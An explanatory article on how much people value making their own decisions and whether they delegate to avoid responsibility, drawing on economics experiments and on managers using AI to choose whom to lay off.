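# Wanting to decide and avoiding responsibility when decisions are made with machines

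## What is the difference between wanting to decide and wanting to be responsible?

Many people want to make their own choices, and many would rather someone else made the painful ones. Economists and psychologists have measured both wishes, first in experiments where people could keep a decision or pass it to another person, and later in experiments where a computer program could take over the decision. The two wishes are easy to confuse because both affect whether people keep a choice or give it away.

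A manager might insist on picking her own pension fund. She reads the fact sheets, ignores the default her employer suggests and would resent anybody who chose for her. In the same month, she has to cut four posts from a team of thirty, and she lets a program choose which four. Unlike her pension choice, the layoffs affect other people, who may want to know who is responsible.

Her second decision is realistic enough. In July 2026 the trade publication HR Dive reported a ResumeTemplates.com survey of 1,000 US managers who use AI at work. 59% said they use it when deciding whom to lay off, and 43% said they at least occasionally let it make layoff decisions unsupervised. The figures don't show why. A manager may want to escape an unpleasant duty, be short of time, or think the AI is fairer than she is.

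### Who decides and who answers

A decision right is the authority to make a particular choice, for oneself or for someone else. The manager has the right to make decisions about her own savings, and her employer has given her the right to make decisions about other people's jobs. Delegation means letting another person or a machine make a choice that then takes effect. A recommendation is advice that takes effect only if a human accepts it. If the program only produces a list, and nobody loses a job until the manager signs it, the list is a recommendation.

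In an office, delegation and recommendation can be hard to tell apart. A manager who signs every list unread still holds the decision right but has stopped using it. In the survey, 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, but a manager can't disagree with a recommendation she hasn't looked at. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) raised the same difficulty about an earlier poll, in which managers who reported using AI on personnel matters might have been sorting notes for a performance review or asking ChatGPT whom to fire.

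A lawsuit against Meta depends partly on this point. In July 2026, more than two dozen current and former employees alleged that AI systems had scored and ranked staff, and so helped decide which roughly 8,000 people the company laid off (Starr, *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims*, 2026). Meta replied that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI" (Outlook Business, *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*). The judge refused an emergency order because the workers had not shown irreparable harm (The Spokesman-Review, *U.S. judge won't block Meta from laying off workers*). The ruling did not settle how much the people at Meta had decided themselves and whether they had just accepted some decisions from AI systems.

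Responsibility has three senses here. Felt responsibility is how much a decision-maker regards the outcome as her own doing. Attributed responsibility is how much observers credit or blame her for it. Researchers measure this with ratings, or by letting observers reward or punish. Assigned responsibility is a legal, contractual or organisational duty to answer for an outcome.

Suppose the program picks an employee who was on medical leave. The manager tells herself that the ranking made the choice, and feels little responsibility. The employee's colleagues saw the manager's name at the foot of the letter and blame her entirely. Meanwhile, the company's rules may make the head of personnel answerable, even though he or she never saw the list. A more scrupulous manager might feel responsible for a choice that nobody else blames her for. Assigned responsibility can also be disputed. CUHK Business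 School describes a case in which a job applicant says that software from the firm Workday screened him out because of his age, race and disabilities, while Workday argues that it is not liable for hiring decisions.

This doesn't settle whether the manager behaved well. *Better Safe than Sorry*, an article on risky choices in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, distinguishes being responsible for an outcome from acting responsibly, and notes that someone who leaves an outcome to chance may still have to answer for doing so. The same is plausibly true of someone who leaves a decision to a program. If the program is fairer than the manager, using it could be the responsible thing to do, but she would still be responsible for having used it.

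A person can want to decide without wanting to answer for the decision. For example, a manager may quietly adjust a program's settings until it names the people she had in mind, then say the program chose them. People can also accept responsibility for decisions they didn't make, as when a minister or chief executive takes the blame for a subordinate's choice.

### Putting a price on a decision

If the manager were asked how much she values making her own choices, she could answer without giving anything up. Much of the research on delegating to AI has relied on surveys and hypothetical scenarios, and *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that preferences stated this way may not match what people do in a live task. Respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) put a median value of $8.99 a month on AI agents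 that would support them at work, and $2 on agents for mental health and emotional support. Even if accurate, these sums are for a whole service, including the hours it saves, so they cannot show what anyone would pay to make their own choices.

Economists therefore run experiments in which participants' decisions determine how much money they take home, and participants can give up some of that money to keep the right to make a decision or to get rid of it. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain something, and a negative value means that she would pay to be rid of it. Being willing to pay to make one's own decision, instead of having someone else make it, is a demand for autonomy, and being willing to pay to make a decision on another person's behalf is a demand for authority. Responsibility aversion is unwillingness to make a decision because it also affects others.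 People show it when they pay to avoid such a decision or delegate it more often than a similar decision for themselves. Gürdal, Ertaç and Gümren (2020), in *Demand for decision autonomy and the desire to avoid responsibility*, measured willingness to pay for all of these wishes in pairs of people.

Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay*, explain that a person asked how much she would pay for an item has a reason to misstate the amount if she thinks her answer will affect the price. A fixed offer removes that reason but reveals little, because someone who accepts at $2 might have refused $2.01 or accepted $20. The usual remedy is a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The participant names a bid, and then a random draw sets the price. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the item at that price, which may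 be well below her bid. Otherwise, she pays nothing and gets nothing.

Suppose that deciding for herself is worth €3 to a participant, and that every price between €0 and €10 is equally likely to be drawn. If she bids €3 and the price drawn is €2, she pays €2 and gains €1. With a bid of €1, she would have missed that gain. With a bid of €5, she would have had to pay €4 for something worth €3 if the price drawn were €4. Averaged over all the draws, a bid of b euros (up to €10) earns her (3b − b²/2)/10 euros, which is 45 cents for a bid of €3 but only 25 cents for a bid of €1 or €5. Her bid affects whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she can't gain by bidding more or less than deciding is worth to her.

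The experimenter can find negative values by giving the participant the decision by default and letting her bid to have somebody else make it. If she will pay up to €1.50 for that, her willingness to pay for the decision right is −€1.50.

The procedure depends on participants not knowing the price in advance. Berry and colleagues recount that Goethe tried something like it in 1797, when he invited a publisher to bid for a poem against a secret price in a sealed envelope, but his lawyer spoiled it by telling the publisher the figure. Even when the price stays secret, honest bidding is certain to be the best policy only for people who value a gamble by weighting each outcome by its probability, and many people don't. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* notes growing evidence that bids shift with the range of prices in the draw. When Berry and colleagues sold water filters in northern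 Ghana, more people accepted fixed offers than the bids had predicted. The exact number of euros that people will pay to decide is therefore somewhat doubtful, but a difference between two groups who faced the same draw is more reliable.

We also can't tell from an honest bid why a person wants to choose. If the manager expects the pension fund she would pick to earn €200 more than the default, and cares only about that money, she should pay up to €200 to choose it, even if choosing gives her no satisfaction. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, call this the instrumental value of a decision right. Its intrinsic value is what a person would pay for the right beyond the value of any better result it brings. If the manager would pay up to €230, the intrinsic value is the last €30.

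### Reasons for letting a decision go

Delegating a decision is just as ambiguous. The manager may expect the program to decide better because it has more performance data than she does. She may want to avoid spending days reading thirty personnel files. She may expect to blame herself if her own choice turns out badly, which is called anticipated regret. Or she may want other people to blame her less. Only some of these motives involve responsibility, and an observer who sees only that she delegated cannot tell which ones she had.

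Experimenters try to separate the motives by changing one thing at a time. If the delegate has the same options and information as the participant, the hope of a better result is less likely to explain why the participant delegates. If deciding and delegating take the same few clicks, saving effort can't explain the choice. People can regret choosing a pension fund as easily as ordering a layoff, even if nobody else knows they made the decision, whereas blame depends on other people finding out who chose. An experiment can therefore hide the decision-maker's identity and see whether people delegate less. People may delegate to escape blame even if delegating doesn't actually shift it.

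The most useful comparison is between deciding for others and making a similar decision for oneself. The task, effort and skill are the same in both, so any extra delegation when deciding for others ought to come from their presence. But this comparison doesn't fully separate avoiding responsibility from expecting a better result. The University of Zurich's *Deciding for others* describes research in which responsibility for other people lowered decision-makers' confidence although their competence had not changed. Someone in that state may delegate because she sincerely expects a better result, even though responsibility caused her self-doubt.

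People can have another motive when they decide together. Across five studies, *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (2025) found that consumers were more open to an algorithm when choosing jointly than when choosing alone, because joint decisions made them value neutrality. A couple who let an app pick the restaurant, for example, may simply want to avoid an argument.

### When the delegate is an algorithm

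Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a human. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants make forecasts, such as how well business students had done, based on their admission files. Participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. The human forecasts of the students had 15–29% more error than the model's. Yet participants who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human.

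Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. Their participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The two results are compatible, since Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also tended to favour the model if they had not seen it make mistakes.

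Later reviews suggest the aversion is conditional and rather small. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) summarises an analysis of 163 studies, in which people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which approached zero in the most recent years.

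Some of what remains may be a demand for autonomy. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked people to predict bicycle rentals with or without a model's help. 51.1% of participants chose to use the model when they could not change its predictions, and 73.9% did when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles. Showing them how the model worked made no significant difference. They may have enjoyed the control, or they may have wanted it for an instrumental reason, because they believed they could correct the model's errors.

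In all these forecasting experiments, the participant's own bonus was at stake but nobody else's livelihood was, so they measure trust and control far better than responsibility. Algorithm aversion would give the manager a reason to keep both of her decisions, while responsibility aversion would give her a reason to hand over the decision about layoffs. It is not obvious which is stronger. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people were reluctant to let machines make morally consequential decisions about third parties, which are the decisions a responsibility-averse person would most want to give up.

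The founding experiments on autonomy and responsibility aversion did not involve machines, so applying their results to AI is an inference that only experiments with machines can test. A participant who gave up a decision in the studies by Bartling and colleagues or Gürdal and colleagues gave it to another participant, who had money at stake and whom others could blame. A program has no money at stake, and nobody can punish it in the ordinary sense. Passing a decision to a program might therefore relieve a manager less than passing it to a colleague would, if everyone treats the program as her tool. Or it might relieve her more, if she doesn't feel that she has burdened anybody.

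## Will people pay to decide, or pay to avoid deciding for someone else?

On average, people will pay to make their own risky decisions, and will also give up some money, though less, to make them for somebody else. Gürdal and colleagues found this in pairs where one person made both people's decisions by default. Depending on the version of the experiment, either that person or their partner could state how much they would pay to change that arrangement.

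### Reading the sign of a payment

Suppose Ayşe and Berk each have €10, which can be kept or gambled with equal chances of becoming €25 or being lost. By default, Ayşe makes one choice about her own €10 and another about Berk's. Any winnings from Berk's €10 go only to him.

In one version, the experimenters ask Berk how much he would pay to choose for himself. If he would pay up to €2, he has a demand for autonomy. If he would rather pay €2 to leave the choice to Ayşe, his willingness to pay is negative, and he wants to delegate.

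In the other version, the experimenters ask Ayşe what she would pay to stop choosing for Berk. She will still make her own decision whatever she answers, so if she would pay €1, she is paying only to be rid of Berk's decision, which is responsibility aversion. If she instead turns down an offer of €1 for letting Berk choose, she has a demand for authority, and the euro she gives up is its opportunity cost.

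As with the manager's pension fund, neither price reveals a motive. Berk may pay only because he expects Ayşe to gamble €10 that he would rather keep. Ayşe can't earn anything from Berk's gamble, so she must have another reason to pay her euro. She may believe that she chooses better than he does and want to help him, or she may like being in charge.

### Who wanted authority and who paid to avoid it

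Like the Berk who would pay to choose and the Ayşe who would turn money down, the average participant in the experiment did not avoid responsibility. They did, however, value deciding for a partner less than deciding for themselves.

The true gap may be wider than the difference in prices. Berk has to buy a right he lacks, while Ayşe only has to refuse to give up one she already has. People often want more for something they already have than they would have paid to get it. If that happened here, it raised the price of Ayşe's authority but not of Berk's autonomy.

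The average can also be positive when many people would pay to avoid deciding. Suppose that seven out of ten people in Ayşe's position would give up €1 to keep choosing for their partner, and the other three would pay €1 to stop. The group would then pay an average of 40 cents per person to keep choosing.

Gürdal and colleagues found that when a loss was likely, participants with other-regarding preferences were more likely to pay to avoid deciding for their partner. These participants cared about what other people received as well as what they received themselves. This makes sense if a partner's loss is painful only to somebody who cares about the partner. When an organisation lets people opt out of hard decisions, the people who opt out may therefore be the ones who would have worried most about getting them right.

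However, these participants may have paid out of respect for their partners' autonomy rather than aversion to responsibility. When one person in a pair stops deciding for her partner, the decision returns to him, and it is his money at stake. Most people seem to value making their own choices, so a considerate person might pay to let her partner make his. It is less clear why this respect should depend on the odds, although she might think that people care more about choosing for themselves when they stand to lose.

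When a manager lets a program choose whom to lay off, the employees still don't get to choose, so she can't be doing it out of respect for their autonomy. It is not known whether considerate people who pay to avoid deciding for someone else would also pay to pass the decision to a program.

Men were more likely than women to demand autonomy and authority at the same time. Two of the same researchers, Ertaç and Gurdal (2012), had earlier found a similar difference in *Deciding to decide*, when they asked people whether they were willing to make a risky decision that would affect a whole group's payoffs. *Personality, Group Decision-Making and Leadership*, their companion paper on participants' personalities, reports that 55% of women and 86% of men were willing. Among both men and women, those who did not want to decide scored higher on agreeableness, roughly a tendency to be considerate and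 cooperative, and lower on openness. The agreeableness result fits the later finding about people with other-regarding preferences, but an agreeable person may also stand aside because somebody else seems keener to decide.

The gender difference seems to develop with age. *Understanding Gender Differences in Leadership* (2020), a large field experiment, found that boys and girls were equally willing to make risky decisions for a group as children, but differed widely as adolescents. The share of girls willing to decide was 39% lower in the older sample. The researchers linked most of this drop to lower social confidence, measured by whether the girls would perform a task in public. Some reluctance to decide for others may therefore be reluctance to be watched, which would exist even if the decision didn't affect anyone else's money.

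### Choosing differently for other people

People who keep the right to decide may still use it differently when their choice affects someone else. In the experiment by Gürdal and colleagues, participants with other-regarding preferences tended to take less risk for their partners than for themselves, which economists call a cautious shift. Participants who wanted to avoid responsibility also tended to change their choices when they had to decide for their partner. The same discomfort with deciding for someone else could lead people to pay to avoid a decision or to make it differently.

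Caution is only part of the explanation. *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2015) reports two experiments in Munich in which some participants chose only for themselves and others chose for both themselves and an anonymous recipient. The decision-maker and the recipient always received the same amount, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

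The first experiment had 144 participants, a third of whom were passive recipients. The rest made 40 choices between a safer option and a riskier one. A typical choice was between €6 for certain and an even chance of €12 or nothing. Others involved losses, such as a certain loss of €6 or an even chance of losing €12 or nothing.

People who were responsible for a recipient chose the safe option more often than people who chose only for themselves when the choice involved gains, and slightly less often when it involved losses. The effect of responsibility for losses was not statistically significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the effect for gains.

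Pahlke and colleagues doubted that the decision-makers were guessing what a more timid recipient would want, because the decision-makers on average rated themselves as more averse to risk than the typical participant. Their caution did suit the recipients, who privately marked whether they were satisfied with each choice. When only gains were at stake, recipients were satisfied with 87% of the safe choices and 59% of the risky ones. For losses, the figures were closer, at 72% and 60%.

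Two explanations for the caution over gains were still plausible. People might follow a social rule to be careful with other people's money. Or they might be more careful because the decision covered twice as much money, since people generally take fewer risks as the stakes rise. Under either explanation, people should be cautious whatever the odds, so the second experiment, with 180 participants, varied the odds. Participants chose between a sure amount and either a 90% or a 10% chance of winning €10.

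When the chance of winning was 90%, responsibility again made people more likely to take the sure amount. When it was 10%, responsibility made them, if anything, more likely to gamble. The increase in gambling was not statistically significant by itself, so the evidence that responsibility makes people bolder is weaker than the evidence that it makes them more cautious. But the two changes differed significantly from each other, which is hard to explain if responsibility just makes people more careful in general or raises the stakes.

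Pahlke and colleagues concluded that responsibility exaggerates people's existing attitudes to risk. Most people would rather have a certain €9 than a 90% chance of €10, yet prefer a 10% chance of €10 to a certain €1. The two options in each pair are worth the same on average. Prospect theory, a widely used description of how people choose under risk, explains this partly by assuming that people give small probabilities too much weight. If responsibility strengthens such tendencies, people who decide for others may weigh the odds less accurately than people who decide for themselves.

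### Choosing what nobody will blame

Fear of blame might explain some of these changes. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* starts from the idea that people can take credit for accepting a sure gain for somebody else, but are clearly responsible if they accept a sure loss, whereas a gamble lets them blame bad luck. People should therefore favour sure gains and avoid sure losses more when they choose for others. That fits the difference between gains and losses in Munich, but it doesn't easily explain why responsibility didn't make people keener on a sure gain when the alternative was a 10% chance of €10.

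Another way to avoid blame is to choose what the people affected would have chosen. An adventurous investor who manages her relatives' savings along with her own would then buy more bonds than if she were investing only for herself, and a timid investor would buy more shares. If these changes cancelled out, a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that responsibility had no effect.

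In *The Impact of the Level of Responsibility on Choices under Risk*, Eijkelenboom, Rohde and Vostroknutov looked for this movement towards the middle by giving the same people several tasks. In each task, participants in Maastricht made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the number of safe choices measured their caution. Someone who cared only about the average payout would have made four safe choices. When people chose for themselves, the most common number was six.

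Participants did one task for themselves alone, one for themselves and one other person, and one for themselves and three others. In a fourth task, two participants discussed their choices in an online chat and had to agree on what to choose for themselves and three others. As in Munich, everyone affected by a choice received the same payoff.

The average number of safe choices barely differed between the tasks, but individuals' choices changed. When the number of other people affected rose from one to three, cautious participants took more risk and bold ones took less. Both shifted further in the same direction when they decided in pairs.

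Some of this change would have happened anyway. Someone who makes nine safe choices in one task will probably make fewer in the next, because nine is unusual. Eijkelenboom and colleagues therefore had a separate group do all four tasks only for themselves, and used the results to estimate how much people drift towards the average without any responsibility for others. Choices changed by more than this drift when people went from deciding for one other person to deciding for three, and from deciding alone to deciding in pairs.

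Two other comparisons support the theory less. Being responsible for one other person had no clear effect compared with choosing for oneself, and neither did being responsible for three. If fear of blame grows with the number of people affected, the difference between being responsible for no one else and for three people should have been the easiest to detect.

Eijkelenboom and colleagues suggest that people who decide alone move too little towards the common choice because they don't know how unusual their own tastes are, and that talking to another decision-maker gives them better information. The pairs may instead have simply compromised, since 81% of them settled on a number of safe choices between the numbers their two members had chosen separately. But participants who decided alone after the discussion moved further towards the common choice, which counts against compromise as the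 explanation, although the evidence for this shift was weaker.

Nobody in either laboratory could act on any blame they felt toward the decision-makers. Recipients in Munich could record their dissatisfaction, but the decision-makers knew they would never see these records or lose anything because of them, so anything they did to avoid blame was a response to blame they imagined. By contrast, a manager who signs a layoff list knows the people on it and can be identified by them. Pahlke and colleagues expected stronger effects if decision-makers knew something about the recipients, were responsible for more of them, or had less of their own money at stake.

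Taken together, other studies do not show that people are generally more careful on behalf of others. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. Differences did appear in some areas of life, and they depended on whether researchers presented the outcomes as gains or losses. We would also expect an average difference near zero if bold and cautious people moved in opposite directions, as they did in Maastricht.

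How people come to be in charge may matter too. Experimenters usually pick the decision-maker at random for a session of about an hour, and the participants never face each other afterwards. Managers have usually worked for their position and have to live with their colleagues' opinion of them. Jones and Cseh (2021), in *Earning responsibility increases risk taking among representative decision makers*, found that people took more risk for others when they had earned the role. A manager who believes she deserves her authority may therefore take more risk with other people's money than a student who was picked at random.

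## How much is deciding for oneself worth, apart from the result?

When researchers remove any chance that deciding will bring a better result, people still pay to decide for themselves. The average premium ranges from about 5% to 30% of the value at stake, although a large minority would rather pay to have someone else decide. This premium is hard to measure because someone who pays to decide, like Berk with his €2, may only want a better result.

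Economists have often inferred that people value control for its own sake from findings they could not otherwise explain, such as differences in earnings between self-employed people and employees. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) point out in *Choosing (not) to choose* that these unexplained differences could just as well come from errors in measuring people's other motives. For example, if an experimenter slightly underestimates how much Berk dislikes risk, Berk will seem to value control.

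### Comparing what people keep with what they turn down

Bartling and colleagues avoided this problem by finding the point at which a person would only just agree to delegate, then working out what she had turned down until then. Their experiment was a two-player game in which one player held a decision right and could pass it to the other. The amounts below come from a game in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020), which repeated the experiment in France and Japan.

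Suppose Mia holds the right to decide and Jonas may receive it. Whoever ends up with it picks one of two projects, Mia's favourite or Jonas's, and chooses how much effort to put into it. If the project succeeds, the person whose favourite it is gets 220 points and the other gets 190. If it fails, they get 100 each. Effort is a number from 0 to 100, which is also the percentage chance of success. Only the person who decides loses points for effort. The loss is the effort squared, divided by 100, so an effort of 60 takes away 36 points.

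If Mia keeps control, picks her favourite project and makes an effort of E, she earns 100 + 1.2E − E²/100 points on average. Her best choice is an effort of 60, which earns her 136. If Jonas decides instead, he will presumably pick his own favourite, but he will bear the cost of the effort. If his effort is e, Mia earns 100 + 0.9e on average, which comes to 136 when e is 40. If she cares only about her average earnings, she should delegate whenever Jonas would make an effort of at least 40.

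Before she learns what effort Jonas has chosen, Mia states the lowest effort at which she would delegate. Her answer determines whether she gives up control but doesn't change what Jonas does, so she can't gain by misstating it. Suppose she says 60. If Jonas chose exactly 60, she would earn 154 points on average by delegating and 136 by keeping control. Since 60 is the lowest effort she would accept, the decision right seems to be worth the 18-point difference to her. Risk can't be the reason, because the project would have a 60% chance of success either way, and delegating would earn her more whether it succeeded (190 points instead of 184) or failed (100 instead of 64).

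But she may also keep control to spare Jonas, who would have to pay for the effort if he took over. In most games the two chances of success also differ, so her attitude to risk matters too. A second part of the experiment deals with both problems. Each participant sees 20 lotteries and states the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of each. Nobody tells her that the lotteries come from her own earlier choices. Half of them reproduce what she and the other player could have earned if she had kept control, and the other half reproduce what they could have earned if she had delegated at the lowest effort she would accept.

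In the game, Mia was indifferent between keeping control and delegating at an effort of 60. The lotteries offer her the same money at the same odds, and pay a second participant what Jonas would have received, but involve no right to decide. If she values the delegation lottery at 145 points and the control lottery at 125, the right to decide must have been worth the other 20 points to her in the game, and this is its intrinsic value.

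Ferreira and colleagues report that, by this measure, the Swiss participants in Bartling and colleagues' study valued control at 27 points on average. In France and Japan, the averages ranged from 19 to 42 points across versions of the experiment, or 13% to 25% in relative terms. Eighty-nine percent of participants valued their delegation lotteries more highly, on average, than their control lotteries.

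The method's weakness is its complexity. Participants in France and Japan spent about two and a half hours on games, lotteries and tables of effort costs, and Ferreira and colleagues concede that the setting is abstract and demands a lot of rationality. If people set the minimum effort too high because they misjudge the arithmetic, the method will overstate how much they value control for its own sake.

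### Choosing between equally good options

Freundt and colleagues used a simpler method. They found two options that a person liked equally, then asked how much she would pay to choose between them herself. If she really is indifferent, she does equally well whichever option somebody else picks, so she doesn't need to guess what the other person will do.

Their options were also lotteries. Lottery A was fixed, with a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal probability. Over ten choices, a computer adjusted the larger prize to find where the participant switched from A to B. Suppose she prefers A when the larger prize is 2,300 points and B when it is 2,320. The computer then sets the prize at 2,310, on the assumption that she likes the two lotteries equally at that point.

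She now makes ten more decisions about who will choose between A and that version of B. She can make the choice herself at a stated price, or leave it to an anonymous participant who earns a fixed fee whatever happens. Some of the prices are negative, which means she receives a bonus for choosing. If she accepts a price of 60 points and refuses one of 70, choosing is worth about 65 points to her.

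The 1,422 people in the main online experiments would pay an average of 67 points, or 5% of the value of lottery A, to choose for themselves. But while 53.8% would pay to choose, 27.1% would pay to have the other person choose, and 19.1% would pay nothing either way. Those who wanted to choose would pay 14% of the lottery's value on average, and those who wanted the other person to choose would pay 9%.

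The participants seem to have been indifferent between the lotteries. Of the 743 who kept the right to choose and then had to use it, 49.3% took A and 50.7% took B. The average premium was about the same, at 5.6%, among the half of the sample whose earlier choices had been most consistent. People who trusted others less did not pay more to choose, though we might have expected them to if they were protecting themselves against a bad delegate.

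But the average overstates how much the typical participant would give up to decide. The median was only 12 points, less than 1% of the lottery's value, and it was zero in a smaller laboratory experiment with Swiss students. The stakes were also small, since 67 points in the online experiment were worth less than seven pence. We can't tell from this whether someone choosing a pension fund or a medical treatment would also give up 5% of its value, or only a few pence.

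Freundt and colleagues also found that participants' questionnaire answers about how much control they wanted, how much they thought they had, and how capable they felt were all nearly unrelated to what they paid. An organisation that surveys its staff about autonomy may therefore learn little about who would give anything up for it.

### What people like about deciding

Mia may value control because she doesn't want Jonas interfering in her affairs, because she enjoys having power over his, or because she wants to carry out her own plan. Ferreira and colleagues separated these motives by replacing Jonas with a computer program in some versions of the game. In one version, no other person was involved, so nobody could interfere with Mia or be subject to her power. In another, the program made decisions for a passive person who received the other player's earnings. Mia then had power over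 that person, but nobody could interfere with her.

With the program alone, the 58 French participants still valued control at 36.5 points and the 43 Japanese participants at 40.9. Ferreira and colleagues call this motive self-reliance, the desire to implement one's own decision. Adding a passive person raised the value by about 6 points in France and lowered it by about 9 in Japan. Letting a person decide instead of the program then lowered it by about 1 point in France and 12 in Japan. None of these changes was significant at the usual 5% level. Together, the two Japanese changes imply that participants there valued control about twice as much when the alternative was a program as when it was a person.

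The program always picked the project that suited its own side and set its effort at random, and participants knew this. The result shows that people can value control when no other person is involved, but not how they would feel about delegating to a capable AI.

Freundt and colleagues found that when 195 participants could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of another person, the average amount they would give up to choose for themselves fell from 67 points to 33. Among those whose earlier choices had been the most consistent, it fell to 15 points, which was not significantly different from zero. People therefore seem to want to choose for themselves partly because they dislike having another person decide. Some participants may also have thought of the coin toss as their own decision, since they knew exactly what they were agreeing to.

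The two experiments may have produced different results because they gave people different things to control. A player in the delegation game chooses her own effort and therefore her chance of success, so keeping control is rather like doing a job her own way. Someone who only picks one of two equally good lotteries has no plan of her own to carry out, and may care more about who would decide instead.

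Questionnaires give some support to the idea that people value choosing because they value self-reliance. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) measured the preference for making one's own choices in the general population of nine countries. The preference was widespread, and stronger among people who valued self-reliance and personal identity, but it varied greatly between countries. Meemann's doctoral thesis, *On the Economic Value of Decision Rights* (2023), linked the intrinsic value of decision rights to a preference for self-determination. When the decision was about losses, people who disliked interference also valued decision rights more. Aversion to paternalism played no significant part.

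In another experiment, the alternative to control was being unable to choose. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) examines why few households sign contracts that let an electricity company switch off their air conditioning when supplies are short. Participants in the laboratory had 30 seconds to find words in a grid, earned $1 for each word and could pay for another 30 seconds. They then said what flat fee they would pay for the extra time instead of facing a lottery in which the time was usually cheap but sometimes not for sale.

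Suppose the extra time is worth $3 to a participant, and the lottery gives her a 90% chance of being able to buy it for 75 cents and a 10% chance of not getting it at all. If she is neutral about both risk and control, she should accept a flat fee of up to 97.5 cents (0.9 × $0.75 + 0.1 × $3). If she would pay up to $1.17, her control premium is 20%. Korting's participants had an average premium of 9% to 32%, and 76% of them had a positive one.

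Nobody took over the decision in Korting's experiment, so distrust of a delegate can't explain the premium. But participants may have overestimated how much the option to buy more time would earn them, and the reasons they gave fit this. The premium also rose almost in proportion to the stakes and to the probability of losing the option, as it would if people overvalued the option by a fixed percentage. Some of the premium may therefore come from overestimating the earnings. Freundt and colleagues' method is better at excluding this mistake, which could be one reason their premium is smaller.

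Korting also compared her estimates with those of Bartling and colleagues, whose participants showed a premium of 18% to 26% when the two players' interests coincided and a lower one when they conflicted. Korting suggests that people in charge may have disliked imposing a worse outcome on the other player. If so, the value of control in those games is the pleasure of deciding minus the discomfort of being responsible for somebody else.

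### When choosing is a chore

In all these experiments, the average person valued control. Yet people routinely accept default pension funds and let websites sort their search results. *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do so to avoid thinking about the options.

They gave online participants in the United States 18 investment problems, two of which were only attention checks. In each, participants had $2.25 and had to invest $2 of it. A typical problem offered a choice between a guaranteed $2 and four coin-toss gambles, ranging from one that paid $3 or $1.50 to one that paid $6 or nothing. Participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out, or pay nothing and accept the choice of "Pat", an earlier participant who had mostly made the most common choices. They did not find out what Pat had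 chosen.

Two groups of participants had already worked through all the problems before they learned about Pat. In the first group, if participants kept control, the experimenters carried out their earlier choice. This group let Pat choose 31% of the time. The second group had to select an option again if they kept control, and they let Pat choose 46% of the time. People who were seeing the problems for the first time let Pat choose 55% of the time.

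Blame doesn't explain these differences well. Participants were investing their own money, and nobody else could lose from their choice. The first two groups knew equally little about Pat, paid the same fee for control and would have been equally responsible for the result. Many in the second group saw a reminder of their earlier choice and only had to select it again. Yet they gave up control 50% more often than people who could keep it without selecting anything.

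A further experiment makes it less likely that the earlier result arose because a fresh choice feels more like one's own than a choice made ten minutes ago, and because people were avoiding regret and not effort. Everyone in it was new to the problems, and anyone who kept control had to select an option. In one version, people who gave up control could skip the problem almost every time. In the other, they still had to select an option, in case the experimenters decided to use it. People gave up control 52% of the time when doing so could save them the thinking, and 43% of the time when it couldn't.

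The 43% also show that effort isn't the whole explanation, since they had other reasons, such as keeping the 25 cents or believing that Pat would choose well. When Dykstra and colleagues described Pat as someone who had made the least common choices, participants new to the problems gave up control 17 percentage points less often. Saving time seems to have mattered little, since both experienced groups took about 17 minutes and leaving out the fastest tenth of participants did not change the result.

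The fee was 11% of participants' starting money, a larger share than the average person in Freundt and colleagues' experiment would have paid just for the pleasure of choosing. In the easiest condition, people still kept control 69% of the time. They probably did so largely because they preferred their own investments to those Pat might have picked, so we can learn little from the 69% about how much people value control for its own sake.

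This also helps explain a difference between the two experiments. Dykstra and colleagues' participants gave up control less often when the alternative was a random pick than when it was Pat. A random pick could easily give them an investment they disliked. Freundt and colleagues' participants liked both lotteries equally, so a coin toss could not leave them with one they liked less, and they paid less to avoid it than to avoid having a person choose for them.

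Dykstra and colleagues found no consistent difference between men and women in how often they gave up control. But when other people were offered a reward for guessing accurately, they predicted that women would give up control 11 to 12 percentage points more often than men. They also wrongly expected people without a college degree to give it up more often. A manager with the same beliefs might take decisions away from employees who would have liked to make them.

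In *The Value of Choice*, Grüner and Rohde (2022) found that even a simple additional choice can deter people. They asked members of a large German survey panel to pick one of three lotteries, with real money at stake. One group saw all three at once. The other group first decided whether to take a lottery the researchers had preselected or go on to choose between the remaining two. The researchers hid nothing from them, so anyone who preferred one of the remaining lotteries could still get it with one more decision.

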